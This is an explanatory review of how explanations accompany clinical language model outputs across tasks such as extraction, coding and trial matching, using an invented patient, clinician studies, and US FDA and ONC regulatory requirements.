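# When clinicians need explanations from language model outputs, by task type

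## Tasks, readers and kinds of explanation

Language models are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to classify, search or write text. In medicine they work mostly on the electronic health record, which holds a patient's admission notes, radiology reports, test results and discharge letters. *The consensus-based CINEX guideline for reporting clinical information extraction studies* (Reichenpfader, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that physicians spend 37% of their working time in the record and nurses 22%, more of it looking things up than writing.

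A model can shorten that search, but somebody still has to act on its output or sign off on it. No current system is guaranteed to be accurate, and *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* reaches the common conclusion that clinicians cannot rely blindly on the predictions. An explanation is whatever a system shows alongside an output to help a person judge it. Which explanations help depends on the task and the reader.

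### An invented patient

The following note is invented, and so is Mr K.

> Mr K., 71. Breathless on stairs. Metformin stopped in March after eGFR fell to 28. Denies chest pain. Father had MI at 60. ?early heart failure, BNP pending.

Metformin is a common drug for type 2 diabetes. The eGFR, or estimated glomerular filtration rate, measures how well the kidneys filter blood. Healthy young adults have values of around 90 or more, and 28 means severely reduced function. MI means myocardial infarction, or heart attack. BNP is B-type natriuretic peptide, a hormone that a strained heart releases into the blood, and "pending" means that the laboratory has not yet reported the result. "Denies" means that the patient, when asked, said he did not have the symptom. The question mark in front of "early heart failure" means that the condition is suspected.

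Software could misread this note in several ways. The word "diabetes" does not appear. The patient's father had the heart attack. The doctor mentions chest pain only to record that the patient has none. March is given without a year, and "after" leaves unclear whether the kidney result was the reason for stopping the drug. Reichenpfader and colleagues ask anyone who publishes an extraction system to report how it handles uncertainty, negation, time, and confusion between the patient and a family member.

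### The tasks

Most of the work that language models do on clinical text falls under eight headings. Each comes with a question about Mr K.

| Task | Input | Output | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity extraction | A note or report | The drugs, conditions, tests and dates in it, each with its type | Which conditions in the note are Mr K.'s own? |
| Relation extraction | A text and the entities in it | Links between entities | Was the fall in eGFR the reason for stopping metformin? |
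| Event extraction | A note or report | Things that happened, with their dates and participants | When did Mr K. come off metformin, and is he still off it? |
| Medical coding | The record of a visit or hospital stay | Codes from a standard classification of diseases and procedures | Does the note support a code for heart failure? |
| Criteria matching | A patient's record and the entry criteria of a trial or cohort | A verdict on each criterion: met, not met or undetermined | A trial admits adults with heart failure and an eGFR of at least 25. Does Mr K. qualify? |
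| Question answering from a record | A question and a patient's record | An answer drawn from that record | Has Mr K. ever had a heart attack? |
| Question answering from guidelines | A clinical question and a body of guidelines or articles | A recommendation or finding, with its source | Can Mr K. go back on metformin at an eGFR of 28? |
| Diagnosis and risk prediction | The record up to a given moment | A suspected condition, or the probability of a future event | How likely is it that Mr K. has heart failure? |

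The first three rows are forms of information extraction, which turns free text into structured facts, though the category has no sharp boundaries. Reichenpfader and colleagues define extraction as finding instances of pre-defined types of information in unstructured text. Their definition includes question answering in which the system copies the answer from a document, but they exclude summarising. The text need not be about a patient. In *Clinical Insights*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2024) list extraction from medical articles alongside medical coding and querying health records.

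Research has focused heavily on extraction. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care*, a review by Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues, covers 226 studies published up to March 2024. Of these, 174 (77%) concentrated on extraction, and only a few went on to use the extracted facts for diagnosis or prognosis. The tasks also depend on one another. A trial-matching system that attributes the father's heart attack to Mr K. will misjudge any criterion about previous heart disease, even if the rest of its reasoning is sound.

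### Who reads the outputs

Mr K.'s treating clinician must decide whether to wait for the BNP, order a heart scan or change a drug. Reviewers check model outputs without treating the patient. A medical coder decides which codes the record supports, and may later have to defend them to a payer. A trial screener decides whether to approach Mr K. about a study. Someone writing a systematic review, which pools the results of published research, reads study reports instead of patient notes and decides whether an extracted figure belongs in the analysis. Abstractors, who copy cases into disease registries, are also reviewers.

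*Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer's work. Software first checks that every required field has a value and that the values fall within a sensible range. Cases that fail these checks, or in which the system has low confidence, go to a reviewer, who sees the relevant passage highlighted in the source, resolves the case and links any correction to that passage.

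Developers and auditors review outputs in bulk to decide whether a system is fit for release, needs repair or should be withdrawn. A convincing explanation of one case helps little with that decision.

Most studies of language models in health care are aimed at physicians. *Large Language Model Architectures in Health Care* (Leiser, Guse and Sunyaev, 2025) sorts 114 studies by intended audience and counts 69 for physicians, 32 for researchers, 23 for patients and 17 for students, with some studies in more than one group. Coders and trial screeners are not among these four largest audiences, although they handle much of the extraction work.

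### Five kinds of explanation

An evidence span is the exact source text that a system cites to support an output. For the output "metformin: discontinued", it would be the words "Metformin stopped in March". When the answer comes from a guideline, the span is a passage in that guideline. Chen and colleagues want extraction systems to return the supporting passage and its position in the document, so that an auditor can trace the value later. Many products give something coarser, such as a citation to a whole document, and the reader then has to search a note of several pages. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* adds that the clinician must still judge whether the cited evidence supports the claim.

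Feature attribution gives each input word a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. Two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate these scores from outside the model. On a screen the result can look just like an evidence span, because both colour words, but the span gives information about Mr K. and the scores give information about the model. If a model predicts heart failure and the highest score falls on "71", the reader learns that age contributed most to the prediction but learns nothing new about the patient's heart. *From principles to practice* therefore recommends that the interface make clear that attribution describes model behaviour and does not show causes.

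The scores are easy to misread even when the model is simple. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that weights words by how often they occur. When several words appear together and jointly predict an outcome, the model divides the weight among them, so a less important word that appears alone can get a larger weight than any of them. With more complex models, according to *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026), long ranked lists of words encourage readers to overinterpret weak signals, and LIME's scores can change between runs because the method samples at random.

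A rationale is a language model's free-text statement of reasons for its answer. It may come before the answer, as step-by-step reasoning, or after it. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a rationale written after the answer. The researchers had models judge whether a trial's primary outcome matched its reported outcome, then put the model's verdict back into the conversation and asked, "Why? Explain your answer." In one case the primary outcome was a reduction in depression and the reported outcome was "GDS scores". The model OLMo explained that the two matched because GDS is a well-known instrument for assessing depression in elderly people. A reviewer who did not know the abbreviation would find that useful. But OLMo wrote the explanation after giving its verdict, so the explanation cannot have contributed to the verdict.

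A similar past case is an earlier patient whom the system retrieves for comparison, such as another man in his seventies with breathlessness, poor kidney function and a diagnosis that doctors later confirmed. *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Collaco, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader category, "example-based" explanation, which also covers retrieved guidelines, articles and database entries. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a guideline passage can support a recommendation directly, whereas a past patient supports only an analogy, and the reader has to decide how close it is.

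Analysis of the model's internals examines the numbers inside the network while it processes a text. Probing tests whether those numbers carry a given piece of information, such as whether an illness belongs to the patient or to a relative. Sparse autoencoders break the network's activity down into "features", many of which match a concept that people can name. Mohammadi and colleagues describe how Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, which changed the model's outputs in predictable ways. This work requires specialist skill and access to the model, so its readers are developers and auditors.

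Some surveys also include documentation that describes a system as a whole. *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* mentions model cards and datasheets, in which developers state what a system is for and what data it is based on. These documents contribute to transparency, but they cannot help a coder with one doubtful code.

### Grounded, plausible, faithful, verifiable

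Four terms distinguish the largely unrelated reasons people call an explanation "good". A claim is grounded if the source it cites supports it. An explanation is plausible if a competent reader finds it convincing, whether or not it describes how the model worked. It is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. An output is verifiable if a reader can check its correctness from what is shown, in the time available. Verifiability therefore depends on the reader's situation as much as on the text. A citation to a forty-page record may be enough for an auditor but useless in a ten-minute appointment.

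The research system *SHIELD* shows how separate the four can be. It uses two models to sort radiology reports by whether the patient needs referral to a bone tumour specialist. A classifier reads the report and labels it no referral, referral, or high-risk referral. A second model, Llama 3.1, then receives the report and the label, with an instruction to extract phrases from the report that justify the label.

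Suppose that a report mentions a destructive lesion in the thigh bone, the classifier labels the case a high-risk referral, and Llama quotes the phrase about the lesion as the explanation. The explanation is grounded, because the phrase appears in the report and supports the label, and an orthopaedic surgeon would probably find it plausible. But nothing ensures that it is faithful, because Llama has no access to the classifier's inner workings, and the classifier may have responded to that phrase or to some quirk of the report's wording. The explanation is only partly verifiable. The surgeon can confirm within seconds that the phrase is in the report, but confirming that the case is high-risk may require the scan, which the explanation does not include. SHIELD's designers acknowledge that they wanted reasons that match the way clinicians think about referrals and did not set out to explain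 how the classifier works.

Plausibility is the easiest of the four to obtain and to overrate. In *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026), human annotators approved of most of the reasons ChatGPT gave, but they rated reasons only for correct outputs. ChatGPT also explained its wrong outputs confidently, so readers cannot tell good outputs from bad by how well the reasons read.

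Researchers disagree about which property medicine should require of explanations. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that in life-critical fields an explanation must accurately reflect the reasons behind the model's decision. *From principles to practice* holds that for systems that generate text, explainability often works better as traceability and verifiability, meaning that each statement links to a dated source and retrieved text is visibly separated from the model's own synthesis. The disagreement seems to depend largely on whether the reader has an independent way to check the output. The sentence in the note is enough to verify the date Mr K. stopped metformin, however the model arrived at it, but no sentence in the note can verify his suspected heart failure.

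### How much research there has been

For a long time, very few researchers working on clinical text addressed explanation. In *From admission to discharge*, Klug, Beckh and colleagues (2024) started with 8,527 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between the end of 2018 and December 2022. They narrowed these to 478 papers on medicine, including 185 on clinical work. Only 21 papers explicitly mentioned explainability or interpretability, mostly as synonyms. The reviewers give the share as 4%, which matches the 478 medical papers, not the 185 clinical ones.

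Roughly 40% of the 21 papers used feature attribution. Another 40% built interpretable parts into the model or used a model simple enough to read directly. Only six reported any evaluation of the explanations, and three of those relied on one or two clinicians. Most of the other researchers simply asserted that their model was more interpretable.

These figures are dated, since Klug and colleagues collected their papers in January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. They remarked that methods for explaining generated text were still lacking, and their search left out medical journals and general machine-learning conferences. No later review appears to have repeated the count in the same way. The closest is by Leiser and colleagues, who searched PubMed and two preprint servers in January 2024. Of their 114 studies, 12 dealt with explainability (10.5%) and 5 with interpretability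 (4.4%). These percentages should not be read as a rise, because the search covered only large language models and the review defined "explainability" more loosely. It included adding explanations to make health information more plausible and easier to understand, which is a looser criterion than explaining why the model gave its answer.

*Position* (2026) points out a weakness in all such counts. Without a formal definition of explainability, reviewers can tell whether a paper studies it only by checking whether the paper claims to. The counts can also vary widely, as reviews of medical AI outside language processing show. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reports an explicit explanation method in 16 of 169 studies, and *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* reports one in 61 of 121, most of which used rankings of feature importance.

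The form of explanation seems to be changing. By the end of 2025, Collaco and colleagues had found nine AI systems for health care that plan and carry out tasks in several steps and also provide explanations. All nine gave explanations in text, most added links to retrieved sources, and attribution was comparatively rare. The sample is small, and none of the systems had reached prospective use with patients.

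The older work also lacked evidence from practice. Among the 226 cancer studies that Kayira and colleagues reviewed, 25 compared a system with current practice in its clinical setting, but none evaluated its usefulness or impact in real-world care. The newest reporting standards also include little about explanation. The guideline that Reichenpfader and colleagues published in August 2026 lists 29 things that every study of clinical extraction should report, including the annotation software and the hardware, but not what the user sees as an explanation.

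## When an output needs an explanation

Most calls for explainable AI in medicine rest on an argument about responsibility, and each of its premises holds for only some outputs. The premises are that clinicians answer for their decisions, that they cannot answer for a decision that depends on something they have no way to assess, and that an explanation lets them assess it. The conclusion is that nobody should expect a clinician to act on an output without an explanation.

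### Answering for a decision

Clinicians answer for the decisions they make. If Mr K. comes to harm, a court or a licensing body will ask what his doctor did, whatever software she consulted. But no clinician makes the decision when software acts alone, for example by sending patients home from an emergency department without anyone looking at the case. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reject the use of "black boxes", systems whose reasons their users cannot understand, in that role. They reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They mainly object that many arguments for explainability assume a black box makes the decision, when it may only advise the person who does.

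Whether clinicians can answer for something they cannot assess depends on what counts as assessing it. Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, such as metformin (McCoy et al., 2022, quoted in Blackman and Veerapen), which Mr K. used to take. A doctor can still answer for prescribing metformin because trials have measured its benefits and harms. Opponents of an explanation requirement want to treat a well-tested model the same way.

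The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug's measured effect usually carries over from the trial to other hospitals, while a model's accuracy may not. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease beat expert ophthalmologists during its development, but poor lighting in a Thai hospital produced many images that it could not grade. Blackman and Veerapen answer that clinicians can anticipate such problems by comparing their own patients with the training data, which requires openness about how developers built and tested the system, not an explanation of each output. Their answer is convincing for differences that people know to look for, such as age or ethnicity, but few would have thought to ask about the lighting.

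The most doubtful premise is that an explanation lets a clinician assess the output. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends explanations that a second method constructs after the model has produced its output, but it reports considerable evidence against them. In one experiment, uninformative explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. In another, explanation methods produced reassuring explanations of untrained models. Some studies found that explanations increased over-reliance, or that people made worse decisions with them than without. Other results were favourable. In a study of chest X-rays, experts who saw highlighted images were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

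Hatherley and colleagues argue that an explanation can help without being faithful in every detail. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and their colleagues rely on those reasons anyway. If an explanation lets Mr K.'s doctor predict how an output would change with an eGFR of 45 instead of 28, she has learned something about when to rely on the output. But the explanation must track the model's behaviour at least roughly, or she will learn the wrong rule.

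An explanation can help a clinician by leading her to evidence that she is competent to judge but has not found. Suppose a system reports a previous heart attack for Mr K, whose doctor has his whole record but no time to read it. If the system also shows her the line "Father had MI at 60", she can see at once that the heart attack was his father's. Blackman and Veerapen argue that a clinician given a treatment recommendation either has other information about the patient, and can weigh the recommendation without an explanation, or has none, and cannot judge the explanation either. Their argument leaves out the clinician who has the information but has not found it, which is a common situation in work with text.

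### Testing instead of explaining

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make the best-known case against requiring explanations. They argue that current explanation techniques fail in ways that can mislead decisions about individual patients. They think rigorous validation is a more direct way to make a system safe and trustworthy, both on data like those the model learned from (internal validation) and on data from elsewhere (external validation).

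*Beware explanations from AI in health care* adds that many of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration are black boxes, so a rule requiring explanations would in practice require post-hoc ones. These methods have performed poorly in imaging. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison in which heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model, were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease.

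Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between validation and explanation a false one. Developers should test every system thoroughly, but whether its outputs also need explanations depends on the tool. Software that speeds up the reconstruction of scans may not need them, while a tool that predicts surgical complications may, if its users are to judge the reasons for the predicted risk.

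They also think that the objection applies mainly to images. When a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody can tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place, because a pixel means nothing by itself. An item in a health record, such as "glucose", has a clear meaning, so a clinician can consider whether it ought to matter. Free text falls between the two. The letters "MI" in Mr K.'s note have a meaning, but highlighting them alone would mislead, because the word that shows whose heart attack it was comes two words earlier.

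Explanations can also expose faults that testing misses. One model that predicted the severity of pneumonia treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, because asthmatic patients had survived more often. They had done so because hospitals gave them intensive care, but a test on records from the same hospitals would have counted the model's predictions as correct. London (2019), a leading defender of accuracy over explanation, replies that the model was right about the risk under normal care and would mislead only someone who used it to decide who should get that care. Still, someone had to notice what the model had learned before anyone could discuss whether it was an error. That is a job for developers before release, since a doctor at the bedside is badly placed to do it.

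Validation also does not show which outputs are wrong, a limit that matters more for extraction than for prediction. If a system extracts 10,000 facts about medication and testing has put its accuracy at 98%, the hospital should expect about 200 errors but will not know which facts they affect. Showing the source sentence next to each fact lets a reader catch an error before acting on it. Source sentences cannot replace testing, however, because they do not reveal drugs that the system missed altogether.

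How much explanations matter may also depend on how long a system has been in use. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) considers them useful when a system is not yet proven in practice, and notes that satisfactory testing before release can be difficult in health care. It also warns that an explanation cannot guarantee any of the other qualities people want from a model. According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues go further, arguing that accuracy is enough for day-to-day decisions and that the best reason to seek explanations is to improve the care of future patients.

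That position suits a stable product with a long record, which language models seldom have. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, point out that companies release new versions quickly and that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. A hospital that switches to a new version cannot assume the old error rate still applies.

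### Cost, consent and liability

Blackman and Veerapen sort the arguments in their 34 publications into nine themes. Under cost, they argue that if developers may choose only among explainable models, the best one available can at most equal the best model of any kind. This is true, but there may be no difference between the two, and Cinà and colleagues note that simple models sometimes match complex ones. The argument is also weak against requiring a link to the source text, which a developer can often add without switching to a weaker model.

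Opponents of requiring explanations for informed consent say that patients have always needed to know a treatment's risks and benefits, but not its mechanism. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors already make many diagnoses without knowing the cause. They cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. Supporters reply that a doctor who can say how she reached a diagnosis shows the patient respect and may help him accept it. Blackman and Veerapen think she can still do this without an explanation of the model's output, because the output is only one part of her reasoning. That is true for Mr K. if the suspicion of heart failure also rests on his breathlessness and test results, but his doctor can tell him little if it rests mainly on the model's figure.

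The ethical case for explanation looks stronger when a system helps to ration care. A patient who loses a place on a waiting list has a claim to know why and to appeal. Blackman and Veerapen accept this as a reason to keep a human decision-maker, who can explain the decision and hear the appeal. They reject the idea that explanations cure bias, because biased data affect explainable models too.

Writers also disagree about liability. Some fear that a doctor who followed an unexplained output could not show in court why following it was reasonable, and that doctors might obey every output to protect themselves. Others say that a court would ask whether the doctor acted with reasonable skill and care, and that expert witnesses would look at how the developer tested the system. Statutory requirements are a separate matter. Blackman and Veerapen compare black boxes to clinical guidelines, about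 half of whose recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors weigh guidelines without obeying them blindly and could do the same with a model. But a guideline usually states which patients it covers and how good the evidence is, which gives doctors a basis for weighing it.

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that clinical AI does not have to be explainable as long as a person makes the decision. Explanations may still be useful, but they did not set out to measure this in their review.

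### What clinicians ask for and what they use

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) put the question to ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They were a convenience sample and already knew about machine learning tools. The interviewers described an imaginary system and asked the clinicians what they would do if it contradicted them. In the intensive care version, an alarm warned of an imminent cardiac arrest that the clinician had not suspected.

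The clinicians saw explanation mainly as a way to justify their decisions to others, such as patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features of the patient had led to the prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement. They would keep using a tool only if it proved right about their own patients, even if its overall accuracy was good. They could accept a less accurate model if they understood why it fell short. Some thought that seeing similar past patients could help them work out a diagnosis, but the idea did not appeal to them for urgent decisions.

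Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, held 11 half-hour interviews with clinicians in the Netherlands. The clinicians had two to thirty years of experience and worked in fields including general practice, surgery and radiology. In about half of the interviews, the clinician asked unprompted what data the model's developers had used, how large the sample was and how they had validated the system. Three of the eight who discussed trust said that it comes automatically once a device has passed testing and certification, as it does with laboratory equipment. Ghassemi and colleagues take a similar position.

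One clinician, however, separated trust from responsibility, and asked how anyone could feel comfortable being responsible for a decision "when it's not your own thought". When Röber and colleagues showed the group three types of explanation, most participants preferred scores for the importance of each feature, because they could read them at a glance. Some also distrusted the scores because they thought a complex decision should not look so simple. The group was small, and the researchers warn that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to agree to an interview.

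Both studies asked people to imagine using a system, whereas *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) observed people using one. It followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as they developed a model to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The clinical part covered three clinicians, nine infants and 73 hours of observation. The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they needed, but the clinicians could not say, so the team showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions.

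The first prediction matched the clinicians' own view, and they showed little reaction. For the second infant, the model gave a risk of 1% while the clinicians were slightly worried, and one of them asked to see what in the video had led to the prediction. The developers then built a graph that showed the predicted risk for each five-second stretch. For the third infant, the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part, noticed a clenched fist, and judged that without other signs it was probably a coincidence. For the eighth, the model gave a risk of 76%, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. They watched the video again and formally assessed the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but wanted to monitor the infant more closely.

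The graph showed the clinicians where to look, much as an evidence span shows a reader which sentence to read, but it did not explain how the model worked. Sporsem and colleagues connect this with Tim Miller's "evaluative AI", in which a system offers evidence for and against several possibilities and leaves the conclusion to the user. Miller's approach takes more effort than accepting a recommendation and is less suited to quick, low-stakes decisions. The study was small, involved no language model, and examined trust and working habits, not whether the second look made the assessments more accurate.

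Together, the three studies suggest that clinicians want to compare an output with their own judgement, and that they can show what helps them do this better than they can describe it in advance. None of the three included interviews with coders or trial screeners about their work.

### Matching the explanation to the risk

Mesinovic and colleagues propose that hospitals introduce language models in four phases, with more demanding explanations as the clinical risk rises.

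| Phase | Use | Risk | Explanation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Administrative work, such as documentation and discharge summaries | Low | Basic traceability |
| 2 | Patient education materials and appointment summaries | Moderate | Explanations adapted to the patient's literacy |
| 3 | Recommendations that a clinician oversees | High | Step-by-step rationale, checked against guidelines |
| 4 | Autonomous triage and treatment suggestions, with regulatory approval | Very high | Full transparency, auditability and a changing account of the risk |

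The scheme is untested. Mesinovic and colleagues say only that they adapted it from "best practices and emerging literature". It usefully varies its requirements between systems, but it assigns risk to each task, and errors in one task can carry over into another.

Suppose a phase 1 tool drafts a discharge summary for Mr K. and mistakenly lists "previous myocardial infarction" among his conditions, when it was his father who had the heart attack. Some months later, a phase 3 tool processes the summary and recommends daily aspirin because Mr K. has had a heart attack and guidelines recommend aspirin for people who have. The reasoning is valid, and the guidelines do recommend aspirin for such patients. A clinician who checks both may well approve the prescription, and the aspirin then raises Mr K.'s risk of bleeding even though he never had the heart attack it was prescribed for.

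Only the basic explanation from phase 1, a link from the diagnosis to the sentence about the father, would have exposed the error. The second tool must also keep this link so that the clinician can see it before prescribing. The scheme calls for traceability in phase 1, but a hospital that reads "low risk" in the table may decide that nobody needs to check the links, and the table doesn't require later tools to keep them.

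The step-by-step rationale in phase 3 may itself contain factual errors. In the same article, Mesinovic and colleagues warn that the reasoning language models write out is often not factually grounded. Checking the rationale against guidelines would catch a wrong recommendation, but not a wrong fact about the patient.

### Four questions for any task

Outputs with the same risk level can differ in four ways that matter to the reader: whether the reader can check the output directly, how much judgement it took to get from the source to the output, how serious an error would be, and how much time the reader has.

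If a clinician can check an output directly, it is most useful to show her the information she would check it against. Otherwise, she has to rely more on how well the system has performed in testing, and an explanation adds nothing if she cannot check that either.

The amount of judgement a task requires determines whether the source text is enough to verify the output. Copying a date from a note requires almost no judgement. Deciding whether a patient meets a trial criterion can require a good deal, and estimating the probability of a disease requires more. As tasks require more judgement, a quotation from the source proves less, and the reader needs to see the evidence for and against the conclusion and what information is missing.

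An estimate of the harm an error could cause should include every use that someone may later make of the output, as the aspirin case shows. When errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as when software sorts letters by department, a tested error rate may be enough. An explanation that takes longer to read than the original task would have taken saves no time, and a busy clinician will probably skip it.

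Two questions about Mr K. differ greatly in how much explanation their answers need. The first is whether he still takes metformin. The source sentence lets his doctor check the answer in seconds and with little judgement, although she also needs the date of the note in case someone has restarted the drug since. A mistake could be serious, because prescribers generally avoid metformin when the eGFR is below 30. But serious errors don't always call for elaborate explanations, and here the sentence and the date are enough.

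The other question is how likely it is that he has heart failure. If the model estimates 70%, his doctor cannot check that figure yet, and estimating it takes a good deal of judgement because breathlessness has many other causes. An estimate that is too low delays treatment, and one that is too high leads to tests and drugs he does not need. His doctor needs the findings for and against heart failure, a clear statement that the model did not have the BNP result, and evidence of how accurate such estimates have been for similar patients. If she has time to wait for the BNP result, she can check the estimate against it, and the model's reasons will matter less.

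## What regulators require to be shown

Laws in the United States and the European Union require some developers of medical software to give users information about it. Most of these requirements cover the system as a whole: what it is for, what data its developers used and how it performed in testing. A few cover a single output, such as why the software suggested heart failure for a particular patient. A developer can describe the system once in a document, but has to produce a new explanation of the output for each patient.

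### The American test for decision-support software

In US law, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it. In December 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways. It was issued on 29 January 2026 and replaced a version from 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

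Software must meet four criteria to qualify. Criterion 1 rules out software that analyses medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment. A program that reads an electrocardiogram (ECG) trace is a device, but one that reads a cardiologist's written report of the same ECG can qualify. A single laboratory result, such as Mr K.'s eGFR of 28, is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Language models that work only on notes and reports will usually meet this criterion.

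Under Criterion 2, the software must display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as guidelines and published studies. FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of patient information to care. A risk calculator that also used genetic variants with no established relevance would become subject to FDA oversight.

Criterion 3 requires the software to support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. Software that advises patients fails. A list of possible diagnoses or treatments passes, whether or not the software ranks them, but a single specific answer generally does not. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other requirement, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples, close to Mr K.'s case, is software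 that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and BNP. FDA would not enforce the rules for that software, but it would for a version that predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

Criterion 4 is the one that concerns explanation. The software must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. FDA recommends that developers supply four things, in the software or its labelling:

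- the intended use, the intended users and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs as input, with instructions on how to obtain it and how good it must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant information about the individual patient, together with anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value.

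Only the last of these changes from patient to patient. FDA adds that it helps to show how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. The agency warns against information overload and suggests putting the information most relevant to the decision first. Some developers may have to test their design with users.

FDA's examples show how much this can require. In one, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The label states its purpose, users and outputs, but FDA would still treat it as a device because the developer has not made clear which items from the record the software considers, or whether the development and validation data were kept separate. The professional also cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation. This last objection amounts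 to requiring an explanation of the individual output. By contrast, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure meets the standard because it names the guidelines, describes how the patient fits their criteria and reports any missing input.

Both examples are harder to apply to a language model. The guidance mentions AI techniques in general but not language models, and a company that builds a product on another company's model may be unable to describe the training data. FDA does not say whether a written rationale counts as showing how the software applied its logic, or whether anyone must check that the rationale is faithful. A plausible but unfaithful rationale might therefore satisfy Criterion 4 if the criterion is read leniently.

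### When there is no time to review

FDA's position is that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet Criterion 4, however much information it provides, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The agency cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and says it increases when people must act urgently. Software that scans records for sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device.

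The guidance sets no cutoff in hours for when a decision becomes time-critical. FDA treats a prediction for the next 24 hours as a device function but would not regulate a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. It also classes as time-critical a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from data such as daily heart rate, without stating how far ahead the prediction extends. The guidance therefore gives little help to developers of a tool that predicts admission within a month.

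Software must meet Criterion 4 to avoid device regulation, but a developer who cannot meet it may still sell the software as a regulated device. FDA can then judge the evidence that the software is safe and effective, even if users cannot follow how it reaches its recommendations. American law thus accommodates both sides of the dispute over testing and explanation, since developers can either show professionals the basis for each recommendation or submit to FDA oversight. For software that supports urgent decisions, developers have only the second option.

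### Source attributes and their removal

Separate federal rules cover software that comes with an electronic health record. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for record systems. Hospitals and doctors have a strong reason to buy certified products because their Medicare payments partly depend on using them.

ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in January 2024, introduced disclosure duties for "predictive decision support interventions". Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis" to support decisions. This is broad enough to include many uses of language models. Developers did not have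 to offer such tools, but according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, those who supplied one as part of a product certified for decision support had to provide its source attributes.

Source attributes are the kind of facts found in a model card, such as the tool's purpose, data and measured performance. Despite the name, they do not point to source text in a patient's record.

ONC has withdrawn the requirement through its final rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, which has a publication date of 28 October 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* gives 28 December 2026 as the date it takes effect. From then on, developers no longer have to supply source attributes or let users access and modify them, and the related risk-management duties also end. ONC had proposed removing 34 of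 the programme's 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still dropped these disclosure requirements. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that they end for both predictive and "evidence-based" tools.

According to National Law Review, part of ONC's reasoning was that developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users. The developers had an interest in saying so because they bore the cost of the requirement, but their report is believable. Clinicians did ask Röber and colleagues about validation, but asking an interviewer takes less effort than opening a technical document during a clinic. Even if few clinicians read the attributes, a hospital committee could use them to choose between products. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the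 American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged.

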